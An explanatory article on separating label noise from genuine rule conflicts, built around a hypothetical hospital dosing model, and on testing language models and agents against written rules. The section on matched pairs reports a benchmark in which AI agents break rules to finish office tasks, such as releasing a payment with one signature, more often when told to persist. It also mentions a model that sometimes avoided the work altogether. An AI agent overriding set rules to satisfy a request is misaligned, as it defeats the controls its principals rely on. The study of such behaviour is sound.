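CompGCN's results on the brother rule fit the second row, because the data never contradict the rule but the model broke it in 25% of cases. The last two rows both occur in French property sales, where Delplanque and colleagues tested the rule that similar properties sold in the same postcode and year should have similar prices per square metre. For industrial buildings, the data contradicted the rule in 14.1% of cases, while predictions from GraphSAGE, a neural network, contradicted it in only 0.2%, probably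 because a price model smooths out unusual sales. For outbuildings, the data contradicted the rule in 25.7% of cases and GraphSAGE's predictions did so in about 33%. Location and year may not determine the price of an outbuilding.

### Are there more contradictions than noise would produce?

A high contradiction rate is only informative in comparison with the rate of label noise. Suppose the hospital knows that 5% of its labels are wrong at random, and that 400 training orders exceed 10 mg. If Rule A is right, every "approve" among them is an error. The number of approvals, *X*, then follows a binomial distribution:

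$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\eta^j(1-\eta)^{n-j}$$

Here *n* is the number of orders under the rule and *η* is the noise rate. The expected number of approvals is 400 × 0.05 = 20, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. Finding 24 would be consistent with noise, since random errors would produce at least that many about one time in five. Sixty would be about nine standard deviations above expected, and the chance of random errors producing at least that many is below one in a trillion.

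Rule B covers only ten orders. Two approvals among them would be a contradiction rate of 20%, four times the noise rate, but random errors alone produce two or more with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{10} - 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{9} = 0.086$$

This is likely enough to happen by chance that we cannot rule out noise. Finding no contradictions would not prove much either, because a rule with a true contradiction rate of 20% shows none in ten records about 11% of the time.

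A simpler approach is to trust only rules that, say, 90% of the records obey. This fails when more than 10% of the labels are wrong. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) shows this for rules extracted from logs of who was allowed to open which files. With 15% of labels wrong, a correct rule passes the 90% test with probability 0.19 if it covers 36 records, 0.025 if it covers 200 and two in a million if it covers 1,000. Collecting more data therefore makes a correct rule less likely to pass, and the correct rules that do pass mostly cover few records.

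To find out how many records it needs, the hospital must choose the contradiction rate *r* that it wants to distinguish from noise, and how often it is willing to be wrong. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real excess, the approximate number is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)} + 0.842\sqrt{r(1-r)}}{r-\eta}\right)^2$$

For *r* = 20% and *η* = 5%, this gives 22 records. The approximation is rough for such small numbers, and the exact binomial calculation gives 27 if four or more contradictions count as an excess. The table shows how many records are needed for other rates, and how many orders the hospital must collect to get them. It assumes that Rule A applies to 4% of orders and Rule B to 0.1%.

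| Contradiction rate to tell from 5% noise | Records needed under the rule | Orders needed for Rule A | Orders needed for Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 125 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 27 | 675 | 27,000 |
| 10% | about 150 | 3,750 | 150,000 |
| 7% | about 820 | 20,500 | 820,000 |

The hospital has 10,000 orders, which is only enough to detect a large conflict between Rule B and the data. Testing rules with more conditions takes even more orders.

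These calculations depend on the assumed noise rate. If the hospital has a pharmacist recheck 400 random orders and finds 20 errors, the true noise rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Sixty contradictions under Rule A are far too many for noise alone to explain at either end of this range. But 35 would be 3.4 standard deviations above the expected number at 5% noise and within the normal range at 8%. Diochnos notes that many learning algorithms designed for noisy labels also need an upper limit on the noise rate, and that when the noise is random, one can estimate such a limit from a separate set of examples.

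The binomial formula also assumes that errors occur independently. Suppose the 400 orders come from 40 shifts of ten orders each, and on 5% of shifts the clerk logs every order wrongly. The expected number of contradictions is still 20, but the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 13.8, and the chance of 60 or more rises from less than one in a trillion to 1.4%. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati saw the same effect when they planted errors in data covered by 400 correct rules. The rules' average agreement with the labels varied more than six times as much from run to run when errors came in blocks as when they were independent. When errors may come in blocks, the hospital should count shifts or clerks instead of orders.

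Testing 40 correct rules, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce about two false alarms. Dividing the 5% by 40 (the Bonferroni correction) makes false alarms unlikely but raises the number of records needed from 27 to about 60. Rules may also overlap, so that one approval contradicts both Rule A and Rule B.

Rass and Dallinger (2025), in *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression*, handle overlap by fitting all the rules together in one regression. Each rule becomes a term that is large when the rule's condition holds. A negative coefficient on that term means that the labels go against the rule, which may reflect either a badly specified rule or bad labelling. To find the responsible records, they rank records by how much of the prediction comes from that rule's term, a heuristic that they say has no statistical foundation. They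 also insist on writing the rules before looking at the data, because a rule invented to fit a pattern will pass a test on the same records.

### Five changes and what to expect from each

If the contradiction rate is well above the noise rate, random noise at that rate alone cannot explain the contradictions, but several other explanations remain. The effect of a change at the hospital depends on which explanation is correct.

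| Change | Random noise | Concentrated noise | Conflict | Under-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add data from the same source | Contradiction rate stays the same; model's violations fall | Both rates stay about the same | Both rates stay about the same | Few contradictions; model's violations usually fall |
| Relabel the contradicting records | Most labels change | Most labels change | Most labels stay | Few records to relabel |
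| Train a larger model | Little improvement; the model may memorise wrong labels | Violations persist | Violations persist, and may match the real exceptions more closely | Violations fall |
| Change the random seed | Violations move to other inputs | Same inputs | Same inputs | Violations often move |
| Look for clusters | Contradictions spread evenly | Clusters by clerk, shift or difficulty | Clusters by kind of patient | Violations cluster where records are rare |

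Adding data helps with random noise because correct labels outnumber wrong ones. Suppose one label in five is wrong, and the model decides each order by the majority among similar past orders. With five similar orders the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and with 15 only 0.4%. Extra data won't resolve a conflict between the rule and the data, because the new records contain the same exceptions. If the model is under-trained, extra data may help only after longer training, as with Paren's transformer.

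Changing the seed means repeating the training with different random starting weights and a different order of records. Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *REALITrees*, cite earlier work showing that label noise increases the number of models that fit the data almost equally well, and how much those models disagree. Their method lists every small decision tree that fits nearly as well as the best one, then selects the record on which these trees disagree most to be labelled next. They tested it on artificial data with 20 yes/no features, where the true rule was partly an XOR of two of them, and on versions with 5% to 45% of the labels flipped. It outperformed randomised collections of trees, particularly at moderate noise. The hospital could choose orders for relabelling in the same way, but it should add some on which all the models agree, since concentrated noise can mislead every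 model equally.

When many different models fail on the same record, the label may be wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often this is the case in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs that people have relabelled from scratch. All 66 classifiers got the same 1,892 of its 50,000 validation images wrong. Among those with a clear result from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a model could reasonably name a different one. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object in which no model named anything present.

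The examples a model most persistently got wrong were more likely to be mislabelled than hard. But these errors revealed only about a fifth of the wrong labels in the collection, and the classifiers were not required to follow a rule. In the hospital's data, a rare but legitimate exception would also make every model disagree with the label.

Clusters are the most informative sign, but they are also the easiest to misread. Suppose that of the 60 approvals above 10 mg, 15 come from 300 daytime orders and 45 from 100 night-time orders. The daytime rate is 5%, the same as the background noise rate, and the night-time rate is 45%. A tired clerk could explain the difference, but so could a night-time emergency department that treats many patients with high drug tolerance, for whom 12 mg is correct. Conflict is the better explanation if high-tolerance patients get these approvals on both shifts,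 and noise is the better explanation if the night-time rate is high whatever the patient's tolerance. The hospital can't make this comparison if it never recorded tolerance, or if nearly all the high-tolerance patients arrive at night.

### What labels alone cannot settle

The difficulty goes deeper than a missing column. Let *e* be the share of orders under a rule that are genuine exceptions, and let labels be wrong at a rate *η*, whatever the order. An order contradicts the rule if it is an exception with a correct label or an ordinary case with a wrong one, so the data contradiction rate *c* is

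$$c = e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\eta$$

With 60 contradictions in 400 orders, *c* is 15%, and many combinations of *e* and *η* fit it.

| Noise rate | Genuine exceptions | Labelling errors among the 60 contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0 |
| 5% | 11.1% | about 18 |
| 10% | 6.25% | about 38 |
| 15% | 0% | 60 |

The 60 contradictions could all be errors or all be legitimate. Even if the noise rate is known to be 5%, about 18 of them are still errors. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) states more generally that even when noise depends only on the true label, the true pattern cannot be recovered without prior knowledge or extra assumptions.

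The problem is worse when the noise rate depends on the input, because each kind of order can have its own *η*. This is the realistic case. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that difficult or ambiguous cases are more likely to get wrong labels. Its framework deliberately degrades inputs and has a pool of voters label them, so researchers know why each error arose. The hospital has no such control over its data. A 45% approval rate at night could arise because many orders were exceptions and all were labelled correctly, or because none were exceptions and many were labelled wrongly. Every statistic computed from the orders would be the same in both cases.

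Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that in the worst case, any method that learns only from noisy labels has an excess error proportional to the average noise rate. Simply fitting the noisy labels already achieves the best possible bound. They conclude that learning from noisy samples is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the noise. *MIND* (2026), for example, recovers noise rates by assuming that errors come from a limited number of hidden "modes", each with its own fixed pattern.

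One fairly mild assumption does allow the hospital to read a conflict from the labels. Suppose that for a given kind of order *x*, wrong labels are equally likely in both directions and their rate *η*(*x*) is below one half. If *p*(*x*) is the true share of approvals, the recorded share is

$$\tilde{p}(x) = \eta(x) + (1 - 2\eta(x))\,p(x)$$

which is above one half exactly when *p*(*x*) is. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that under such noise the best classifier stays the same. If pharmacists approved 80% of a large group of similar orders above 10 mg, the true share would have to be between 80% and 100%, and Rule A would conflict with the data. For a group with 15% approvals, the true share could be anything from 0% to 15%. The assumption fails if errors are lopsided. If a software default logged 60% of refusals as approvals and never the reverse,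 most labels could break a rule that has no exceptions at all.

Repeated labelling supplies the missing information. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) shows that records with *C* possible labels need at least 2*C* − 1 noisy labels each, which is three for a yes/no label. Three are needed because a group of similar orders has three unknowns: the share of genuine exceptions, the error rate on approvals and the error rate on refusals. One label per order gives only one number, the share approved. With three labels per order, the hospital can measure the shares of orders with zero, one, two and three approvals, which give three independent numbers because they sum to one.

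Suppose three pharmacists independently judge the 400 orders. If 11.1% are genuine exceptions and each pharmacist errs 5% of the time, all three will approve about 38 orders. If there are no exceptions and each errs 15% of the time, all three will approve about one. A single pharmacist would approve about 60 orders in either case.

The pharmacists should not see the original label, the model's output or one another's answers, because their errors need to be independent. If all three rely on the same wrongly printed dose, they will agree on the wrong answer. Relabelling can also be inconclusive. Guo compared two separate human relabellings of ImageNet and found that they agreed for only 86% of images on whether the original label was right. Outside knowledge can sometimes settle the question with less effort, for instance if patients given 12 mg had no more complications than others, or if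 the drug's manufacturer documents an exception for high tolerance.

### Finding mislabelled records automatically

Relabelling every order is expensive, so researchers have developed detectors that suggest which labels to check first. Most train a model on the noisy data and measure how strongly it disagrees with each label. One measure is the logit margin, which is the model's score for the most likely alternative minus its score for the recorded label. A positive margin means the model disagrees with the label. For example, if an order is labelled "approve" but the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9 and "approve" 0.1, the margin is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2.

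Models tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so errors are easier to detect by averaging a model's outputs over all of training than by using only the final model. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many combinations of measure and averaging method on images and tables. Each detector flagged as many records as there were errors and was scored by the share of errors it missed. No method was best everywhere, but the most reliable one averaged the model's probabilities over all rounds of training and then computed the logit margin. Scoring each record with a model that had not trained on it did not consistently help, although many researchers consider it necessary.

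As with the alarms for unsuitable orders, a detector's flags are less trustworthy when errors are rare. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives the standard formula for precision, the share of flagged items that really are errors:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Here *π* is the share of records that are errors, TPR the share of errors that the detector flags and FPR the share of correct records that it flags by mistake. If a detector flags 80% of errors and 2% of correct records, 91% of its flags are right when 20% of records are errors, but only 29% are right when 1% are errors. Developers often test detectors on data with many planted errors, so the precision they measure won't carry over to a fairly clean set of hospital orders.

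Armstrong, Dobbelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic generation of verifiable rules for deterministic, self-expanding reaction classification*, checked for noisy labels in chemical reactions that language models had sorted into classes. A standard detector estimated the noise rate at 2.19%. It flagged 600 of the 30,802 reactions in the test set, but a language model judged that only 102 of them (17%) involved clearly different classes, which lowered the estimated noise rate to 0.33%. Most of the other disagreements they examined were between overlapping classes, where either label was defensible. However, the model that judged the disagreements may share blind spots with the models that assigned the labels.

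Detectors that rely on a model's confidence will also flag rare cases, whether or not their labels are wrong, because models are usually less confident about them. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) shows this with text messages, about 90% of them legitimate, that simple keyword rules had labelled as spam or legitimate. The five messages that one detector ranked as most likely to be mislabelled were all labelled "spam", and three of them really were spam.

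They correct this with calibration, which adjusts the model's confidence to match how often it is right. The calibrated detector found spam that the keyword rules had missed. Across 19 datasets, calibration stopped detectors from singling out the rarer classes, and models trained after removing the flagged records had lower error. A few dozen labelled records were enough for calibration to help.

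This matters a great deal for Rule B, whose ten orders are rare and mostly carry the rarer label, "refuse". A detector without calibration might flag exactly those ten, and a hospital that deleted all flagged records would lose its only evidence about the rule. Even a perfectly calibrated detector cannot distinguish a genuine exception from an error, since both have labels that differ from those of similar cases. The hospital should therefore send flagged records to a pharmacist for review instead of deleting them automatically.

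### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the noise is random, the hospital can often leave the training data alone, because enough correct labels will outweigh the errors. It should still clean the test data, since a wrong test label makes a correct refusal look like a mistake. If the noise is concentrated, the hospital needs to fix the source, for example by retraining the night clerk or correcting the form, and relabel the affected group. It must not clean the data by changing every contradicting label to match the rule, because that would reduce the data contradiction rate to zero even if the rule were wrong, and erase the evidence of a conflict.

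Sometimes nobody can relabel a record, for instance because the patient has left and the notes are incomplete. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, point out that even knowing the exact noise rate doesn't show which labels are wrong, so a model can do well on average while making unpredictable mistakes on individual patients. Their method draws a plausible set of errors from the assumed noise rates, corrects the labels accordingly, trains a model and repeats this many times. If the resulting models often get a case wrong, the hospital can send similar cases to a pharmacist. These estimates are reliable only if the assumed noise rates are accurate.

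When there are too few records to decide, the hospital should collect more orders that meet the rule's condition. Invented orders are useful only if pharmacists label them, because orders labelled by the rule can test whether the model obeys the rule but not whether the rule is wrong. Sometimes the records lack a feature that the model needs. For example, recording drug tolerance might turn a conflict with Rule A into a pattern that a model can learn.

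Under-training is the only cause that calls for changes to the model, such as a larger network, longer training or labels for intermediate steps. If those fail, the hospital can impose the rule with a penalty or a check on the output. It is also reasonable to impose a rule temporarily while pharmacists investigate, because a needless refusal usually does less harm than an overdose. If the rule genuinely conflicts with the data, the hospital should not impose it permanently, because the system would then refuse the higher dose to patients who need it.

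A rule that really conflicts with the data needs to be revised, and badly written rules may be more common than the people who write them think. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati studied access-control policies, which determine who may do what with which documents. They turned the restrictions in the plain-language descriptions of five public policies into "deny" rules, then compared these with each policy's formal rules on every possible request. The comparison had no label noise, so every contradiction was a real conflict. Of the 23 rules that faithfully transcribed an explicit restriction, 16 denied something the policy allowed.

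Three Claude models that saw only the descriptions did little better, getting 63 of 109 rules wrong. For example, one description restricts invoices to the sales department, but another rule in the same policy lets auditors read them. In 97% of the conflicting cases, the permission came from a rule other than the one the writer was transcribing. Without the check, each of the four writers' sets of deny rules would have blocked between 16% and 78% of permitted requests. A small sample could easily have missed some of the conflicts. A rule that wrongly denies 400 of 600,000 requests has about an even chance of passing a test on 1,000 random ones.

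Revising such a rule usually means narrowing it, as in "refuse above 10 mg unless a specialist has documented tolerance". The narrower rule then needs testing on records other than those that prompted the change. It can also become too narrow. Of the 113 rules that the three Claude models wrote, 12 covered no request, so they passed the check for conflicts only because they could never contradict the policy.

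## How can such conflicts be found in language models that follow written principles?

Suppose the hospital replaces its trained model with a language model and puts its rules in the prompt. If the new model approves a 12 mg order despite Rule A, the hospital has no data contradiction rate to compare with the violation rate. The training text is vast, suppliers seldom publish it, and hardly any of it consists of sedative orders with decisions attached. Many rules are also written in prose. To count contradictions of "do not give advice that could endanger the patient", someone would have to judge every relevant passage, and two careful readers might disagree.

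The model's answers vary as well. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites evidence that models often flip between refusing and complying with the same harmful request. We can therefore conclude little from a single violation. But the hospital can put the same order to the model many times, or change the rule and see what happens, which it couldn't do with past orders.

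### Lapses, habits and contradictory rules

The least serious explanation for a violation is sampling variation, where the model usually follows the rule but has some chance of breaking it on each run.

A settled habit is more serious, because training has made one answer so likely that the written rule doesn't change it. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) looks for habits by asking small language models to depart from a familiar task in a well-defined way, then counting how often they still give the usual answer. Habits are the closest counterpart to the conflicts in the previous section, but they come from training text instead of past orders.

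The rules may also contradict each other, so that no answer obeys them all. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, define this for two rules of equal authority, with conditions *P*₁ and *P*₂ and demands *Q*₁ and *Q*₂. The rules are inconsistent if there is a possible situation *s* such that

$$P_1(s) \text{ and } P_2(s) \text{ hold, but no response satisfies both } Q_1(s) \text{ and } Q_2(s)$$

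Two principles in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, conflict when a developer asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for a program to read. Under one principle, the model should follow such instructions without comment, but under the other it should point out false premises.

Two rules can also be compatible but hard to follow together. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested 231 pairs of simple writing instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". Of the other 216, about 12% failed together significantly more often than their separate success rates predicted, although that share depends on the significance criterion. One such pair required exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions". A person could easily do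 both, but the joint success rate was zero.

### Telling a lapse from a habit

In a hypothetical test, the hospital gives the model each of three orders 20 times in identical words, then 20 times in different words. The prompt always includes Rule A and another rule that forbids stopping a running infusion without a specialist's consent.

| Order | Approvals, same wording | Approvals, varied wording | Answer that obeys every rule |
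|---|---|---|---|
| New patient, 12 mg | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | Refuse |
| New patient, 12 mg, "tolerated this dose last year" | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Refuse |
| Renewal of a running 12 mg infusion, no specialist available | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | None |

The model's approvals of the first order look like lapses. Three approvals in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 38%, and if the model approved such orders at least half the time, the chance of seeing three or fewer approvals would be at most about 0.1%. Approving the second order is a habit, since 20 approvals in 20 put the true rate above 86% with 95% confidence, and rewording made almost no difference. The rules conflict on the third order, so the model breaks a rule whether it approves the order or not. Finding this conflict requires reading the rules, because the counts alone suggest only that the model is unreliable.

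Repeating the same order helps distinguish random failures from consistent ones. If the hospital had tried 20 different orders once each and seen three approvals, the model might have a 15% chance of failing on every order, or it might always fail on those three. Rerunning those three orders ten times each would show which is true. A 15% failure rate would give four or five approvals in 30 runs, and consistent failure would give nearly 30. Simpson and colleagues reran their seven spacecraft errors in this way.

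Voting over repeated runs helps with the first order but not the second. If the hospital takes the majority of five runs, a 15% failure rate falls to 2.7%, and if it requires all five to approve, the rate falls below one in 10,000. These figures assume that runs are independent, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) supports for numerical estimates. In that paper, errors in a model's repeated answers had almost no correlation (−0.010 to 0.032) after accounting for the model's average error on each question.

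Some systems always pick the most likely token, so twenty runs of one wording amount to a single observation, and the hospital also needs the varied wordings. If a system samples its tokens instead, the hospital needs several runs of each wording to compare them. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that comparing single answers confuses the effect of a prompt with sampling variation.

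The answers a test allows can also make a model seem to have a habit it doesn't have. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the values that 24 models stated with their choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between stated values and choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the questions about values. The hospital should offer "ask a pharmacist" alongside "approve" and "refuse", so that indecision doesn't look like a firm preference.

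### Failures that cluster by rule

A hospital with dozens of rules and many test cases for each can check whether failures are spread evenly across them. This extends the previous section's binomial test from one rule to many. If every case has the same chance *p* of a right answer, very few rules should have extreme scores.

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *DiagnosticIQ* on 118 rules that engineers had written for equipment such as boilers and air-handling units. Each rule lists sensor conditions and the faults or repairs to check when they hold. The researchers turned the rules into multiple-choice questions, about 44 per rule, that gave the conditions and asked for the right fault or repair. If a model is right 75% of the time and each rule has 45 questions, chance alone would put only 0.6% of rules, less than one of the 118, at 90% accuracy or better.

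They simulated this for 30 models, using each model's accuracy as *p*. Every model had more near-perfect rules than its simulation, by a median factor of 10.2. The factor was 3.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model, and 45 for Microsoft's much weaker Phi-4.

Lapses spread evenly across rules cannot explain such an excess, so the failures must depend on the rule. De Silva and colleagues conclude that models recognise the shape of a familiar rule without evaluating its conditions. But the simulation assumes that all rules are equally difficult, and differences in difficulty alone would also produce an excess. People's answers also differ from what equal difficulty predicts. When nine engineering practitioners answered 40 of the questions, they were right 45% of the time overall, but all nine got the same 12 questions wrong. If the questions were equally difficult, all nine should miss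 only about one question in 200.

A further experiment gives better evidence of a habit. The researchers reversed the comparisons in the conditions, so that "above" became "below", and added the option "none of the above", which was now correct. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original answer 63% of the time, and none of the eight models tested chose "none of the above" more than 24% of the time. A tendency to avoid that option may explain part of this result, but choosing the original answer after its justification has gone suggests a habit.

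Logical complexity did not make these questions harder. Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate on rules with more clauses, but each additional arithmetic or comparison operation cut its odds of a right answer by 47%. Answers to questions about the same rule also tended to be right or wrong together. Confidence intervals that accounted for this were 3.2 times as wide, equivalent to having a tenth as many questions. A hospital that compares two models on 40 variants of Rule B therefore learns much less than it would from 40 separate rules.

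### Removing or altering the rule

To find out whether a rule affects the verdict at all, the hospital can change the rule and keep the order the same. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, did this with up to 200 cases from each of 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. They deleted the rule, replaced it with a rule from another area, or changed "must" to "must not". For a case *d*, a rule *R* and its altered version *R*′, their measure of sensitivity is

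$$\text{share of cases with } V(d, R) \neq V(d, R')$$

where *V* is the model's verdict. If the two verdicts were unrelated, and a model answered "compliant" at rates *p* and *q* with the original and altered rules, they would differ in *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) of cases. That is about half for the four general-purpose models in the study.

Averaged over five models, deleting the rule changed only 5.3% of verdicts, negating it changed 7.0%, and replacing it changed 8.2%. The four general-purpose models were right in 90% to 92% of cases with the rule, and their accuracy changed by less than four percentage points without it. The fifth model, Llama Guard 3, a safety filter that the researchers adapted to this task, answered "compliant" almost every time and was right in 51% of cases.

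In most cases, then, the facts alone were enough to reach the right verdict, so accuracy could not show whether a model had used the rule. The researchers also looked separately at the cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 of these, and replacing the rule changed the verdict in 73% to 100% of them. The models could evidently use a rule when they needed it, but the selection favours this result, because it includes only cases where the verdict had already differed with and without the rule.

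Models have trouble with nested exceptions, but Sadhu and colleagues did not find that rules with many exceptions had less influence on verdicts. Across the 20 areas, the sensitivity of verdicts to the rules had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the density of exceptions and 0.24 with the number of cross-references, and neither was statistically significant. Of the five features they tested, only grammatical depth, which measures how deeply a sentence nests its phrases, had a significant correlation (0.57), with verdicts more sensitive to rules with deeper sentences. These results are tentative because there were only 20 areas. They also don't show whether models apply the rules correctly, since a model can respond to a rule and still misapply it.

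Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a model ignored the rule. The standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, so the decisive clause may sometimes have been missing. The models were also small or old, all released in 2024. Llama 3.3 70B was three to four times as sensitive on two other legal datasets, which suggests that sensitivity depends heavily on the cases. Asking the models to quote the relevant clause first did not significantly help any of them, and it lowered one model's accuracy by 2.8 points on the cases where verdicts had been least sensitive.

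The hospital can make the test stricter by raising Rule A's limit from 10 to 15 mg and resubmitting the 12 mg order. A model that applies the rule should switch to approval. If it still refuses, it is probably relying on general knowledge about sedatives, and it will make mistakes whenever the hospital's limits differ from common practice. The hospital should also rerun the order with the rule unchanged, since some decisions will change by chance.

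### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two runs that are the same in all respects but one. If the hospital suspects that the words "the ward is waiting" make the model careless, it can submit 100 orders with and without them. Suppose the model breaks Rule A only with the words on 12 orders, only without them on three, and behaves the same way both times on 85. The 85 give no information about the effect. If the words had no effect, the other 15 would be equally likely to go either way, so McNemar's test gives

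$$2\sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{15}{j}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{15} = 0.035$$

which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used matched pairs to study AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They wrote 97 office scenarios in which an agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment with only one of its two required signatures. In one version the user states the rule, and in another it appears only in an internal document. They ran each version with and without persistence, meaning instructions to keep going until the task was done and up to six automatic reminders when the agent stopped early. A program checked whether the agent had changed the item that the rule protected.

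| Average violation rate, 12 models | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User states the rule | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Rule appears in a document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 439 pairs, a violation occurred only with persistence. The average rates imply that in about 85 pairs a violation occurred only without it, presumably by chance in many cases, because each condition ran only once. The overall effect is far too large to be chance, but a single pair cannot show that persistence caused the violation. Testing that for one scenario would have required running both conditions many times.

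In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 89% of a sample of these violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Few of them therefore happened because the agent failed to retrieve the rule. They look more like a habit of putting the user's request first, which was the reason agents most often gave.

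The effect of a rule's position is harder to isolate than the effect of persistence. All 12 models broke document rules more often than user-stated ones. Without persistence, Gemma 4 31B broke user-stated rules 1.5% of the time and document rules 66.0% of the time. But the user also said which items the rule covered, while with a document the agent had to combine the procedure with what the payment tool showed. Some of the gap may come from that added difficulty.

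An agent may also keep a rule only because it failed to do the work. The smaller model gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool, so in some of the runs where it broke no rule, it had not done the task. Lee and colleagues included versions without any rule partly to detect excessive caution. They tested only open models, in one software setup.

### Comparing several models

When rules are unclear or contradictory, models trained on them may resolve the problem in different ways. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used these differences to search for faults in written principles. They paired values from a list of 3,307, such as "business optimization" and "task adherence", and had models write requests that set the two against each other. They then gave the resulting scenarios, over 300,000 in total, to 12 models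 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement on a scenario was the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each value, whichever was larger. If half of the answers scored 5 on a value and half scored 1, the disagreement would be at least 2, above the researchers' threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most models.

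They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using three models as judges, one of which (o3) was also among the five. The often-quoted result that violations were 5 to 13 times as frequent where models disagreed is based only on scenarios in which all five models failed the check. All five failed in 1.1% of random scenarios and 5.1% of those with high disagreement among the OpenAI models. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest, where at least one model still passed in about nine scenarios out of ten.

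When all five models fail in different ways, the written principles may be at fault. In one case, a request for risky information might have come from a genuine researcher. Helping broke a safety principle, but refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions. In another case, two answers about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions both failed the demand for "an objective point of view". That demand is more ambiguous than contradictory, because the Model Spec doesn't settle what counts as objective.

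The judges were not very reliable either. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and the 9.7% rose to 49.4% if one objection was enough to fail an answer. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that a judge may change its verdict on a rule when it sees the full set of rules, and that this inconsistency grows with the size of the set.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement, because models learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Almost every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and the overlap was greater for more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote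 of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

If five models all approve a 12 mg order, they may share a habit, so the hospital cannot count their agreement as five independent judgments. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends using models from different companies and using their disagreements to find unclear passages rather than taking a vote. Models from different companies can still share errors, but they are less likely to share all of them.

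### Checking the text of the rules

Xie and colleagues point out that disagreement between models is an imperfect sign of contradictions in the rules. Models may disagree because one is less capable or learned from an older version of the rules. They may also all resolve a real contradiction in the same way, and so show no disagreement. The surest way to find contradictions is to search the text of the rules.

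Xie and colleagues looked for such conflicts in the release of the Model Spec dated 18 August 2026. They split it into 405 rules, which makes over 80,000 pairs, and grouped related rules of equal authority into 32 batches. Claude Opus 5 examined each batch five times. It could report a contradiction only if it described a concrete situation, argued that no response could satisfy both rules, and explained why nothing else in the document resolved the contradiction.

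The search produced 13 reports, and two reviewers confirmed five of them as genuine, at a cost of about $11 each. When the researchers dropped the evidence requirements, the same model produced 221 reports, of which only three were genuine. Giving it the whole document at once produced none. In many false reports, the model had overlooked an exception elsewhere in the text.

Nobody knows how many contradictions the search missed. It also looked only for clashes between two rules, but three rules can be impossible to follow together even when each pair is compatible. Suppose the hospital tells the model to explain every refusal in at most 50 words, to give five reasons, and to use at least 12 words for each reason. The model can follow any two of these instructions, but five reasons of at least 12 words each take at least 60 words, which exceeds the 50-word limit.
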